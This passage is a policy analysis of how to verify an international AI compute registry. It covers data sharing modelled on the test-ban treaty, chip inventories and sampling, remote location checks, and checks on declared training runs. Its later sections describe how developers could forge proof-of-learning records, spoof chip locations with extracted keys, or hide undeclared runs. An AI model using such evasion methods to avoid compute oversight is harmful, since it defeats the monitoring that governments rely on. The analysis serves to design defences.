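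CTBTO's data centre, by contrast, sends member states both raw data and its own analysis, according to *International Data Centre*. The data come from sensors that pick up seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. States get automatic lists of events one, four and six hours after they happen, and a bulletin checked by analysts within two days. The centre leaves each state to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

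Under the closed model, other states cannot tell why the agency is silent. Every run may have been legal, the agency may have missed a violation, or a powerful member may have persuaded it to keep quiet. But developers have more reason to declare honestly if only one body sees their code.

Members of the test-ban system can judge the data for themselves if they have experts who can read it. Under the treaty, they can also ask the data centre for free technical help in identifying an event. The CTBTO's annual report for 2025 (CTBTO, 2026) describes an initiative to enable every signatory to analyse the data itself. A compute registry would need something similar, because the United States and China could hire hundreds of analysts, while a small country might rely on an ally's opinion.

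Having more states check declarations independently would catch more violations but also raise more false alarms. Suppose developers file 1,000 honest declarations a year and each checker wrongly suspects 1% of them. A single agency would wrongly suspect about 10 declarations. If ten states each checked every declaration independently, about 96 would be wrongly suspected by at least one state. If each checker notices 60% of real violations, a single agency would miss 40%, while ten independent states would together miss almost none. In practice the states would read the same data and make many of the same mistakes, so both differences would be smaller.

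A dispute in 2026 showed that shared data may not be enough to settle an accusation. In February the US government accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as about 2.75. CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its sensors had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. But the network can only identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data could not establish their cause.

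China denied the accusation. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the country's ambassador in Vienna cited a CTBTO statement that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test. That statement is weak evidence of innocence, because the network could not have identified such a small test. A compute registry's custodian should therefore state its detection limit whenever it reports finding nothing. For example, "We found no undeclared cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents" is much harder to misuse than "We found no undeclared clusters".

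The shared data at least meant that both governments were arguing about the same two events. Going further would have required formally questioning China or visiting the site. The test-ban treaty provides for both, but it still needs nine ratifications to enter into force. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) adds that the years since the alleged test also complicate matters. Sharing data works much better when states can also get access to the evidence.

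An agency that keeps the files closed decides what counts as a violation and how much proof to release. The earlier draft also lets it pause a training run if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour. Anyone who gained control of such an agency could protect one country's developers and delay another's, and other states would have little information to support an objection. The CTBTO has less of this power because its members have the same data it does, although the dispute over China shows that its statements still matter.

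Seismic data is easy to share because it contains no trade secrets, whereas training code is among the most valuable things a developer owns. The matrix therefore follows the test-ban model for totals but stays closer to the earlier draft for individual records and evidence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute itself moved away from the closed model. Scher and colleagues' later version opens every file to the United States and China but guarantees no other party the same access. It also requires inspectors from both governments to approve each monitored run in writing. Under the earlier version, 30 days without a reply counts as approval unless the agency asks for more time.

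### Logs, corrections and penalties

The test-ban treaty allows states to use data they receive in confidence only to exercise their rights and carry out their duties under the treaty. A similar rule for compute would bar a trade ministry from using a foreign developer's declaration to plan subsidies. It would be hard to enforce, because officials cannot forget what they have read. Scher and colleagues point to a related practice among intelligence services, which may not pass on shared information without permission from the service that supplied it.

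Access logs make misuse easier to notice. The log should record the name of each person who searches, which record they open, when and why, and declarants should be able to see searches of their own entries. A developer could then ask why an official had opened its declaration forty times in the month before a licensing decision. But a developer with an undeclared run would also learn from the log that somebody was investigating. The custodian could hide searches made for an investigation from the declarant for up to 90 days, as long as an outside reviewer saw them immediately.

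No single official should be able to open a foreign company's record. Access could require approval from both the custodian and the company's home regulator, and splitting the decryption key between them can enforce this. An independent panel would need the power to overrule a home regulator that refused without good reason. Otherwise, a government could shield its own companies indefinitely.

Declarants also need a way to correct mistakes. A developer that types 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^24 would appear to have crossed the EU's threshold. The custodian should add the correction with its date and reason but keep the original figure, so that a developer that hears about an investigation can't quietly change its numbers.

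The test-ban treaty gives an inspected state 48 hours to comment on a draft of the inspection report before it goes to other states. The state can point out information unrelated to the inspection, and its comments go into an annex. A similar review would suit a compute registry well, since an inspector looking for a training run might easily come across a company's customer list.

The earlier draft treaty lets governments appeal if the agency takes too long to review a training run. Developers should have that right too, since leaving 20,000 rented H100s idle for 30 days would cost $28.8 million at $2 per chip-hour.

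Under the test-ban treaty, a state that abuses its right to request inspections can temporarily lose that right and its right to sit on the Executive Council. A compute registry could similarly suspend access to individual records for a state that leaked a company's record. The state should still receive totals, since cutting it off completely would give it a reason to leave.

### Keeping locations coarse

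A list of exact data-centre addresses would help a saboteur attack the substation that supplies one of them, or help a spy decide which cables to tap or which technicians to recruit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and considers it most acute where a site's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information.

Secrecy achieves little for the largest sites because, as Scher and colleagues note, many are already publicly known. It matters more for smaller or military sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

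A partial answer is to tell other states only which region a site is in. The home regulator would have the exact address, and inspectors would get it once their visit was approved. Even under the START I nuclear treaty, the site coordinates and diagrams that the parties exchanged were classified.

Each region should contain at least, say, five declared clusters, because regions of equal size would not protect every site equally. A square 100 kilometres across might contain twenty clusters near Oslo but only one in the far north of Norway. Capacity should also be given in bands, because a rival could match an exact figure to a company's press release.

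If a registry gives only approximate locations, it is harder for another state to compare the entries with its satellite images. When that state's analysts spot a new building with a large power supply, they need to know whether the owner has declared it. A status check lets them submit the building's coordinates and learn whether a declared cluster is there, without revealing sites they have not already found.

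### A suspected run at a rented cluster

Suppose Japan, Norway and Canada belong to an agreement that requires developers to declare training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A former employee tells the Japanese regulator that a Canadian developer trained a large model in March on 20,000 H100s rented in Norway for 20 days. That is enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Japanese regulator first runs two status checks and learns that the site is a declared cluster and that nobody declared a training run there in March. This proves little, because the developer might have been serving customers or training smaller models.

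Next it looks at the totals. Norway's data centres reported 2 million chip-hours of training for the whole quarter, but the alleged run would have taken 9.6 million. If the tip is right, somebody reported the training as inference or left it out.

Japan now makes a formal challenge and submits the employee's statement with the name removed. The custodian immediately orders the cloud provider to preserve its job logs, which an operator could otherwise delete in minutes. Norway and Canada have 48 hours to reply, the same period the test-ban treaty allows for clarifying a suspicion. Norway's regulator finds that one customer used all 20,000 chips for 20 days and that the cloud provider listed the work as inference. Japan may see this record, but not the customer's other projects.

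The record still doesn't show what the chips were doing, so the next step is to send inspectors. Scher and colleagues require that both the challenger and the inspected state approve the inspectors, who must get access to the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. The inspectors read the logs there. If they find thousands of small, separate jobs for customers, Japan learns only that there was no declarable run. If they find one long training job, every member state receives the developer's name, the dates, the estimated FLOP and the reasoning behind the estimate, while the training code stays with the developer.

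As of December 2026, the Japanese regulator would have no such procedure. It could ask BIS for any file the chips' supplier holds on the data centre's customer checks, but the file would show who owned the customer, not what the customer ran. National Law Review reports that BIS is accepting comments on its rule until 19 January 2027, so an allied government could propose a formal request procedure before then.

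## Checking the chip records

A government that gets access to a chip record still has to check whether the listed chips exist and are at the listed location, and whether the owner has any unlisted chips.

### The stock balance

The basic test comes from nuclear safeguards, where IAEA inspectors compare a plant's accounts of its uranium and plutonium with what they find on site. The same balance works for chips:

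opening stock + arrivals − departures − retirements = closing stock

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 2,000, sells 500 and retires 90. It should end the year with 21,410. If inspectors count 21,360, fifty chips are missing.

Nuclear inspectors call a difference between the recorded and measured stock "material unaccounted for", and at plants that handle powders and liquids it is almost never zero. Some of the material sticks to the pipes, and every measurement has an error. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kilograms, while the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Chips are much easier to account for because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A gap of fifty chips may have an innocent cause, such as a late form, but it isn't measurement error, and inspectors can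 use the serial numbers to identify the missing chips.

A balance can also add up when chips are missing from it. If an owner receives 1,000 chips, reports none of them and keeps them in another building, its accounts will still agree. The figure for arrivals should therefore come from the sellers. Chips that an owner leaves out of its first declaration will also be missing from every later balance, unless they appear in sales records.

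BIS could not draw up this balance today for most sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that BIS's export records show cumulative shipments, not what a site currently holds, and that its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The exception is a group of pre-approved data centres, which must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year.

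### Matching reports along the supply chain

A foundry makes the bare piece of silicon, called a die, and a packager mounts it with its memory. The vendor sells the finished chip to a server maker, which typically puts eight in a server and ships it to the owner. If every company reports what it received and what it passed on, a custodian can see where chips went missing. The reports for one quarter might look like this:

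| Company | Received | Scrapped | Added to stock | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | – | – | – | 110,000 |
| Packager | 110,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 104,000 |
| Vendor | 104,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Server maker | 100,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 96,000 |
| Owners | 95,200 | – | – | – |

The figures agree until the last row, where 800 chips, or 100 servers, have left the server maker without any owner confirming that they arrived. They may still be on a ship. If no owner has confirmed their arrival a month later, investigators know which company's shipments to examine. The packager also has to report how many dies go into each chip, because newer models such as Nvidia's B200 contain two.

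TSMC does much of its own packaging, so the first two reports often come from the same company. Memory makers can supply an independent check. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so a packager that finished 104,000 H100s and scrapped another 5,000 should have used no more than 545,000 stacks. If the memory makers sent it 560,000 and none are left, the packager may have finished 3,000 unreported chips.

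Auditors can also trace a random sample of chips by comparing export licences, invoices, transport documents and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures. Only a few large distributors handle Nvidia's chips, but they sell to many small resellers worldwide, and tracking all the resellers' transactions would not be feasible.

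Matching delivery and receipt quantities do not show who a buyer really is. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC's deliveries could have matched the front companies' receipts exactly. The custodian therefore has to check who owns the buyers as well as how many chips they received.

### Sampling a site

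Checking all 20,000 chips takes a long time, so inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the site's list and ask to see those chips. If 5% of the listed chips are missing, each draw has a 95% chance of picking one that is there. The chance that all 60 draws do so is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.5% are missing, that chance falls to about 26%.

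| Share of listed chips missing | 60 checks | 300 checks | 600 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 45% |

These probabilities depend on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, which favours owners of very large sites. If 1,000 chips are missing from a site with 20,000, 60 checks will probably reveal that some are gone. At a site with 200,000, the same 1,000 chips are only 0.5% of the total, and inspectors need about 600 checks to have the same chance.

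Inspectors also have to spread their checks across many servers, because chips usually leave a building in whole servers. If 5% of the servers are missing and inspectors check 64 chips by opening eight servers, they have only a 34% chance of finding any missing. They should check one chip from each of 60 servers instead.

Honest sites will have a few listed chips missing too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips replaces about 90 a year. If the owner has a month to report each replacement, seven or eight listed chips may already be gone, and a random sample of 60 would include one of them about 2% of the time. One missing chip is a good reason to read the repair log and draw a larger sample, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

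Inspectors can't find unregistered chips by checking a sample drawn from the registry. They have to pick servers at random on the data center floor and check whether the registry lists their chips.

Inspectors need to check more than serial numbers. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they had smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had the right labels to deceive inspectors. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who receives them and make sure the equipment works. Inspectors can check serial numbers first, then use cryptographic signatures to confirm the identity of chips that are switched on.

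Inspectors have to arrive unannounced, because an owner with a week's warning has time to borrow chips or put replicas in place. For the same reason, they should draw the sample only after they arrive, and visit an owner's neighbouring sites at the same time so that one batch of chips can't pass two inspections. Repeated visits also help, since four surprise visits with 60 checks each would find a gap of 0.5% about 70% of the time, compared with 26% for one visit.

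Chips can also be sent to inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe random return requests, in which an owner gets 24 to 48 hours to send certain chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there check the chips and send them back. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip in from another country. BIS could lend the owner replacements in the meantime. The scheme seems well suited to Malaysia or Singapore. A data centre in China would be unlikely to send its chips to an American embassy, so an agreement between the United States and China would need a neutral office.

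After inspectors have counted the chips at a site, cameras can help them avoid a full recount. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes installing cameras mainly to check that declared chips do not leave. The IAEA already uses cameras in housings designed to reveal tampering. Live video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate it in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors place each fixed camera within view of another and ask staff to do unscripted things on camera, such as opening a particular rack.

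### Locating chips by their reply time

A verifier can also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it should have and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

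Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond allows for a distance of at most 100 kilometres:

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia and a landmark in Singapore gets its reply after 3 milliseconds. If the signal travels through fibre, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the landmark. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals in air are faster than light in fibre, so a verifier who wants a limit that no technology can beat should allow 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time, which still puts the chip within 450 kilometres.

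A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip might be far away, the network might be busy, or the owner might have delayed the reply. No owner can make a reply arrive faster than light allows, so the test can confirm that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one.

With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and conclude that the chip is where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this overlap to test cloud providers' claims, since any claimed location outside it must be false. Of the 169 landmarks that replied in its test, one returned a physically impossible time because its recorded location was wrong. A custodian therefore has to check the locations of its landmarks as well as its chips.

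Published estimates of the error in locating a chip range from 20 to 60 miles. The lowest is a best case from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported by Voltgrid News, which took it from the website Tech Times. It probably comes from *Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report from September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, gives about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* gives a median of about 60 miles. The figures are compatible, because the lowest is a best case and the highest is a median. An error of 20 miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay, and 60 miles to about one millisecond. Even an error of 60 miles is usually small enough to identify the country.

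Fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Spread over 20 million chips, the landmarks would cost between 13 and 63 cents per chip each year.

The main difficulty is that honest replies vary in speed. The verifier has to set a deadline that slow honest replies can meet, and each extra millisecond gives a dishonest owner another 100 kilometres in which to hide a chip. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing this variation by building a 5G radio into the chip's package and giving each data centre its own base station. In the paper's simulations, honest replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, compared with about 39 on ordinary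 5G. The verifier rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away, while on ordinary 5G it rejected every relayed reply only once the distance reached 2,000 kilometres. But the simulations covered a single chip on an otherwise idle network, and chips already in use have no such radio.

A custodian should not act on one late reply, whatever the network. If a test wrongly rejects one honest reply in a thousand, a registry that checks a million chips a day will get 1,000 false alarms daily. Rajaraman and colleagues found that permanently disabling a chip after one late reply would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. They propose flagging a chip only when at least nine of its last 1,000 replies fail. In their simulated data, this rule flagged no honest chips and caught every chip whose replies came through a relay of 100 kilometres or more. Their design also stops a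 chip from computing until it passes again, which a registry doesn't need. The Chip Security Act, as quoted by CAIS Action Fund, does not require a "kill switch".

The method also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the landmark, which would then answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the main security issue and expects chips to need better protection against tampering. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead of a key. Their method correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests, which is promising but is little evidence of how well it would work for a registry of millions.

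A chip in a warehouse or on a ship cannot reply, so this method cannot detect a diversion until the chip fails to come online where it should. A military site might also refuse to connect its chips to outside servers, so inspectors would have to check those chips in person.

### Whether remote location is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the Chip Security Act's requirements "untested" and "potentially infeasible". That is hard to reconcile with the reaction Representative Bill Foster remembers from Nvidia's representatives, "yeah, of course we can do this", which Newsroom America relays from MIT Technology Review. Foster cosponsors the bill and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, so his word alone is not strong evidence. The association also has an interest, because its members would have to build and pay for the mechanism.

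Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet already uses a similar method to track its own AI chips and protect them against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia demonstrated its own version privately before release, according to unnamed sources cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia's version estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with the company's servers. A former Intel firmware engineer interviewed by AI Frontiers did not think the update would take Nvidia much work.

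It is fairer to call these methods untested. All of these examples involve a company tracking its own chips or a demonstration with a willing owner. Nobody appears to have published a field trial in which the owner tried to deceive the verifier, which is the case that matters for smuggling. Voltgrid News notes that no outsider has checked even how many chips Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers. A useful pilot would put a few hundred chips at sites unknown to the verifier, let a skilled team try to disguise some of them, and publish how often the verifier was wrong.

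The association's strongest word, "infeasible", is hard to defend for a system that only has to tell Malaysia from China when the chips' owner has ordinary skills, though it may well be right for one that has to withstand a determined state with physical access to the chips. The bill seems to require something closer to the first system, since Avellar and Grunewald quote it as calling for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. A June 2026 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have the government study which mechanisms work and what they cost, so even the bill's supporters in Congress had not fully settled the question.

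CSET has also compared the options and concluded in September that location signals were the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Rajaraman and colleagues report that CSET considered these signals most feasible when combined with physical inspections. That combination makes sense for a registry because remote checks can cover millions of chips every day, while inspectors can look for tampering at the few sites where the replies seem wrong.

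### Chips the registry never saw

The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because its early inspections there concentrated on particular facilities. It has since drawn on a much broader range of information about each country. Chip inspectors would face the same problem, because checks on declared sites reveal little about undeclared chips.

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate of about 140,000 in 2024, or 10% of China's training capacity, and notes that other estimates reach 40%. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Nvidia said in October that authorities and the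 media had found only an insignificant amount of diversion. This statement covers only the diversion that others have found, so it doesn't contradict the larger estimates.

Investigators who rely on public records find few of the chips that reach restricted destinations. C4ADS, a non-profit funded mostly by the US government, examined procurement, customs and ownership records. Tom's Hardware reports that it traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia for 2022 to 2025. The Financial Times reported that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in just three months of 2025. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records explicitly named the chips, so it must have missed many others.

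Such records are still useful for choosing whom to investigate. Some of the valuable shipments that C4ADS found had no recorded weight or freight cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, shortly before export controls tightened. A registry would let investigators check whether the buyer of a suspicious shipment had confirmed receiving it.

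Payment records can support a prosecution but usually come late. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on charges of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about who would use them. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in this and similar cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. By then, a buyer could have finished several training runs.

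Older chips need a different approach because many were sold before anyone kept a registry, and they may not support remote location. TRT World reported that when Nvidia first showed its location feature, the company was still exploring how to extend it to older chips. Waiting for these chips to break would take too long. If 0.45% failed each year, about 98% would still work after five years. Owners might replace them sooner, but the used chips would then go to someone else.

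American export records don't cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese foundries make. A registry could include these chips only if China required its companies to report them. Without that requirement, other governments would have to rely on estimates of Chinese production, which can reveal a large discrepancy in a country's total but not where the missing chips are.

Satellites and power meters can help find places where undeclared chips run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection and notes that infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat. Neither method can tell AI training from climate simulation without other evidence. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly identifies a site as training AI.

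That missing figure matters because most large users of electricity aren't hiding AI clusters. Suppose a country has 1,000 industrial buildings that use a lot of power, and ten of them contain undeclared AI clusters. If a test flags 90% of the buildings with hidden clusters but also 5% of the others, it will flag nine buildings correctly and about 50 wrongly. More than four in five flagged buildings would have no hidden cluster. Inspectors should therefore first compare the flagged buildings with business records, building permits and the registry's own list of declared sites.

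Small sites are even harder to spot. Training BLOOM, an early large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, Ansari notes. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what 120 H100s need, and far too little to stand out on a satellite image. Partly for this reason, and partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through their narrow supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

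Analysts can use the stock balance to decide what to search for. If a country's records leave 20,000 H100s unaccounted for, they can look for a building with an unexplained demand of 25 megawatts, and then for groups of smaller sites if they don't find one. If only 1,000 are unaccounted for, the chips would need about 1.25 megawatts, which many factories use, so analysts would do better to start with the customs and payment records of the companies that last held them.

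## Checking reported compute use and declared training runs

A government with a complete list of chips would know where they are, but not what they are computing. It would still need to find out whether declared training runs are what developers say they are, and whether anyone has used the chips for an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate questions.

The two questions are connected because a developer can lie about its declared work in two ways. It can understate a large run to stay below a threshold. It can also overstate harmless work and use the spare chip-hours for a secret run. For example, it could claim that half its chips were used all spring to answer customers' queries. A verifier who looks only for understated runs will accept the inflated claims, and the reported chip-hours will still add up to the expected total.

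### Two estimates of a run's size

Developers calculate the FLOP of a training run, and there are two standard ways to do it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compare them. The first is the rule of six operations per parameter for each token:

training compute in FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

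Of the formula's six operations per parameter per token, about two go on making a prediction and four on working out how to adjust the model. The formula counts only active parameters, because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. It ignores the extra computation that long texts require, but this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation.

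The second method is to calculate compute use from the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%. The verifier also has to know the number format, because a chip's peak speed depends on it.

Suppose a developer declares a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. That comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The cloud provider reports that the developer rented 20,000 H100s for 24 days, and the developer says it trained the model at 16-bit precision.

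| Assumed utilisation | Size of the run in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| 22% | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 2.5 × 10^25 |

The declaration could be true only if the chips ran at about 22% of their peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the developer paid $23 million for them, so it had good reason to use them more efficiently. The verifier should ask for logs of how many tokens the cluster processed per second and calculate the real utilisation from them. Hardware faults are unlikely to explain such a low figure. When Meta trained Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, and this lowered utilisation by only around 1%.

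Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when analysts had to guess some inputs. They would treat a difference of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That margin is very lenient near a threshold, since a developer could declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 8 × 10^25 and stay within it. A regulator could reasonably start asking questions when the gap is well below a factor of two, and allege non-compliance only when it exceeds a factor of ten.

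Comparing the two estimates doesn't help much if the developer supplies both. If it reports half its real token count and half its real rental days, the estimates will agree but both will be false. The verifier therefore needs at least one input from another source, such as the cloud provider's bill or the electricity meter. The EU AI Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. In the example above, 20,000 H100s drawing 25 megawatts for 24 days would use about 14 gigawatt-hours, so a developer that documented seven would need to explain the difference.

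A finished model's test results are also evidence of how much compute was used to train it, because performance improves fairly predictably with training compute. Regulators could use these results for spot checks without seeing any technical secrets. But algorithms improve quickly, so if a model performs better than expected for its declared compute, the developer may have under-reported compute or used a more efficient algorithm.

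Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulators. It is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. It also suits a registry, since a cloud provider can confirm chip-hours but usually doesn't know how many tokens its customer used. Its main weakness is that it can't separate two jobs sharing the same chips.

Both methods depend on what counts as training. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, partly because developers can reuse the data for other models. But a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count. Two honest developers could therefore declare different totals for identical runs, and a verifier might mistake the difference for cheating.

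### Snapshots and partial re-runs

These estimates can show that a declaration is plausible. To find out whether the declared training really produced the model, a verifier has to examine the run itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this by having chips keep occasional records of the models they are working on. With the re-running step spelled out, the procedure goes roughly like this:

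1. While a chip is working, its firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. To save space, it can keep a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights instead.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run. This contains the code, the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
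3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the developer points to the moment in a declared run when the model had those weights. If it can't, the chip was probably working on something undeclared.
5. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one and repeats the training on the declared data.
6. If the result is close enough to the later checkpoint, that stretch of the run passes.

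Inspectors need only a fairly small sample because a large run leaves traces on many chips. At 40% utilisation, completing 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s. In a country with a million H100s, that is one chip in 300, but inspectors who read the snapshots from 1,000 random chips would have a 96% chance of including at least one used in the run. This assumes that each chip saved a snapshot during the run and that nobody tampered with the firmware.

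A developer would not want to give its weights and training data to a foreign inspector, so the re-run needs a place that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster that the two sides control together. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips so that it can be confident in the results. The developer supervises and controls what leaves the room. It can search staff for storage devices, watch the cables and enclose the room in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The cluster takes in the training code and weights and outputs only something like "pass" or "fail".

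The verifier's cluster can be much smaller than the developer's. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours, or twelve days on 250 H100s. Choosing the chips is harder. Reproducing a run closely calls for the same model of chip the developer used, but if the United States were checking a run on Huawei's chips, it might suspect Huawei of hiding a backdoor in them. Baker and colleagues suggest also converting the code to run on the verifier's own hardware and comparing the results.

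They list building such a cluster as an unsolved challenge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the necessary infrastructure "a tall order". The task is easier within one country, because developers already give confidential files to tax inspectors and other officials, and a court can punish a leak.

### Attacks on proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues (2021) introduced the re-running step in *Proof-of-Learning* so that developers could prove they had done the work of training a model. They judged the method by whether an attacker could forge the record with less computation than honest training takes, because there is little point in forging it if that takes as much computation as training.

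The amount of computation needed to forge a training record matters to a registry because a developer could invent harmless training runs to explain chip-hours that it spent on something else. If forging a record took a tenth of the declared computation, the developer could use the other nine tenths for undeclared work.

Later researchers found forgeries that took less computation. The scheme has to tolerate small errors because the same training gives slightly different numbers on different chips, and sometimes on the same chips. The researchers' attacks exploited this tolerance. An attacker can alter the training process so that a false record falls within it.

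*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi and colleagues, 2023) combines several tests. Re-running training takes a lot of compute, so the verifier re-runs only a small part of the run and applies less demanding tests to all of it. The verifier checks that the weights started from random values and that the data came in a random order the developer could not choose. It also tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it has just seen, as real models do, and looks for sudden jumps in the weights.

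The last test catches a forgery that re-running would probably miss. Suppose a developer joins the records of two different runs and presents them as one. Every stretch is genuine except the one at the join. If the record has 1,000 stretches and the verifier re-runs 50 of them, the chance of picking the false one is 5%. A graph of the weight changes would probably show the false stretch immediately.

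Choi and colleagues' tests covered every attack on proof-of-learning published at the time. But Baker and colleagues note that there has been little experimental testing and that the defences are rules of thumb, so someone may find a new way round them. They give the example of a developer that submits "training" code that just overwrites the weights with values computed in advance. A verifier therefore has to inspect the code as well as run it.

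Reinforcement learning poses a more practical problem, because the model generates much of its own training data as it goes and nobody can fix a random order for the data beforehand. Frontier developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so verifiers lose one of the strongest defences against forgery for much of this training. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might instead check that the developer did not generate the data in a way that helps an attack, but this idea is untested.

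The time needed for checking looks manageable. In the experiments in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), verifiers repeated 50 of a run's 1,000 passes through the data, which took 6.1% of the original training time. The only tested attack that succeeded was partial forgery, in which the attacker does most of the training honestly and fakes the rest. With 50 checks, an attacker who faked 1% of the run would escape detection about 60% of the time, and one who faked 10% would escape about 0.5% of the time. Faking 1% would also gain the attacker little, since 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run is only 10^23 FLOP.

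That scheme aims to make cheating unprofitable. This works well against a contractor who wants to be paid for training he has not done, but it is much less reassuring against a government willing to lose money to hide a military project.

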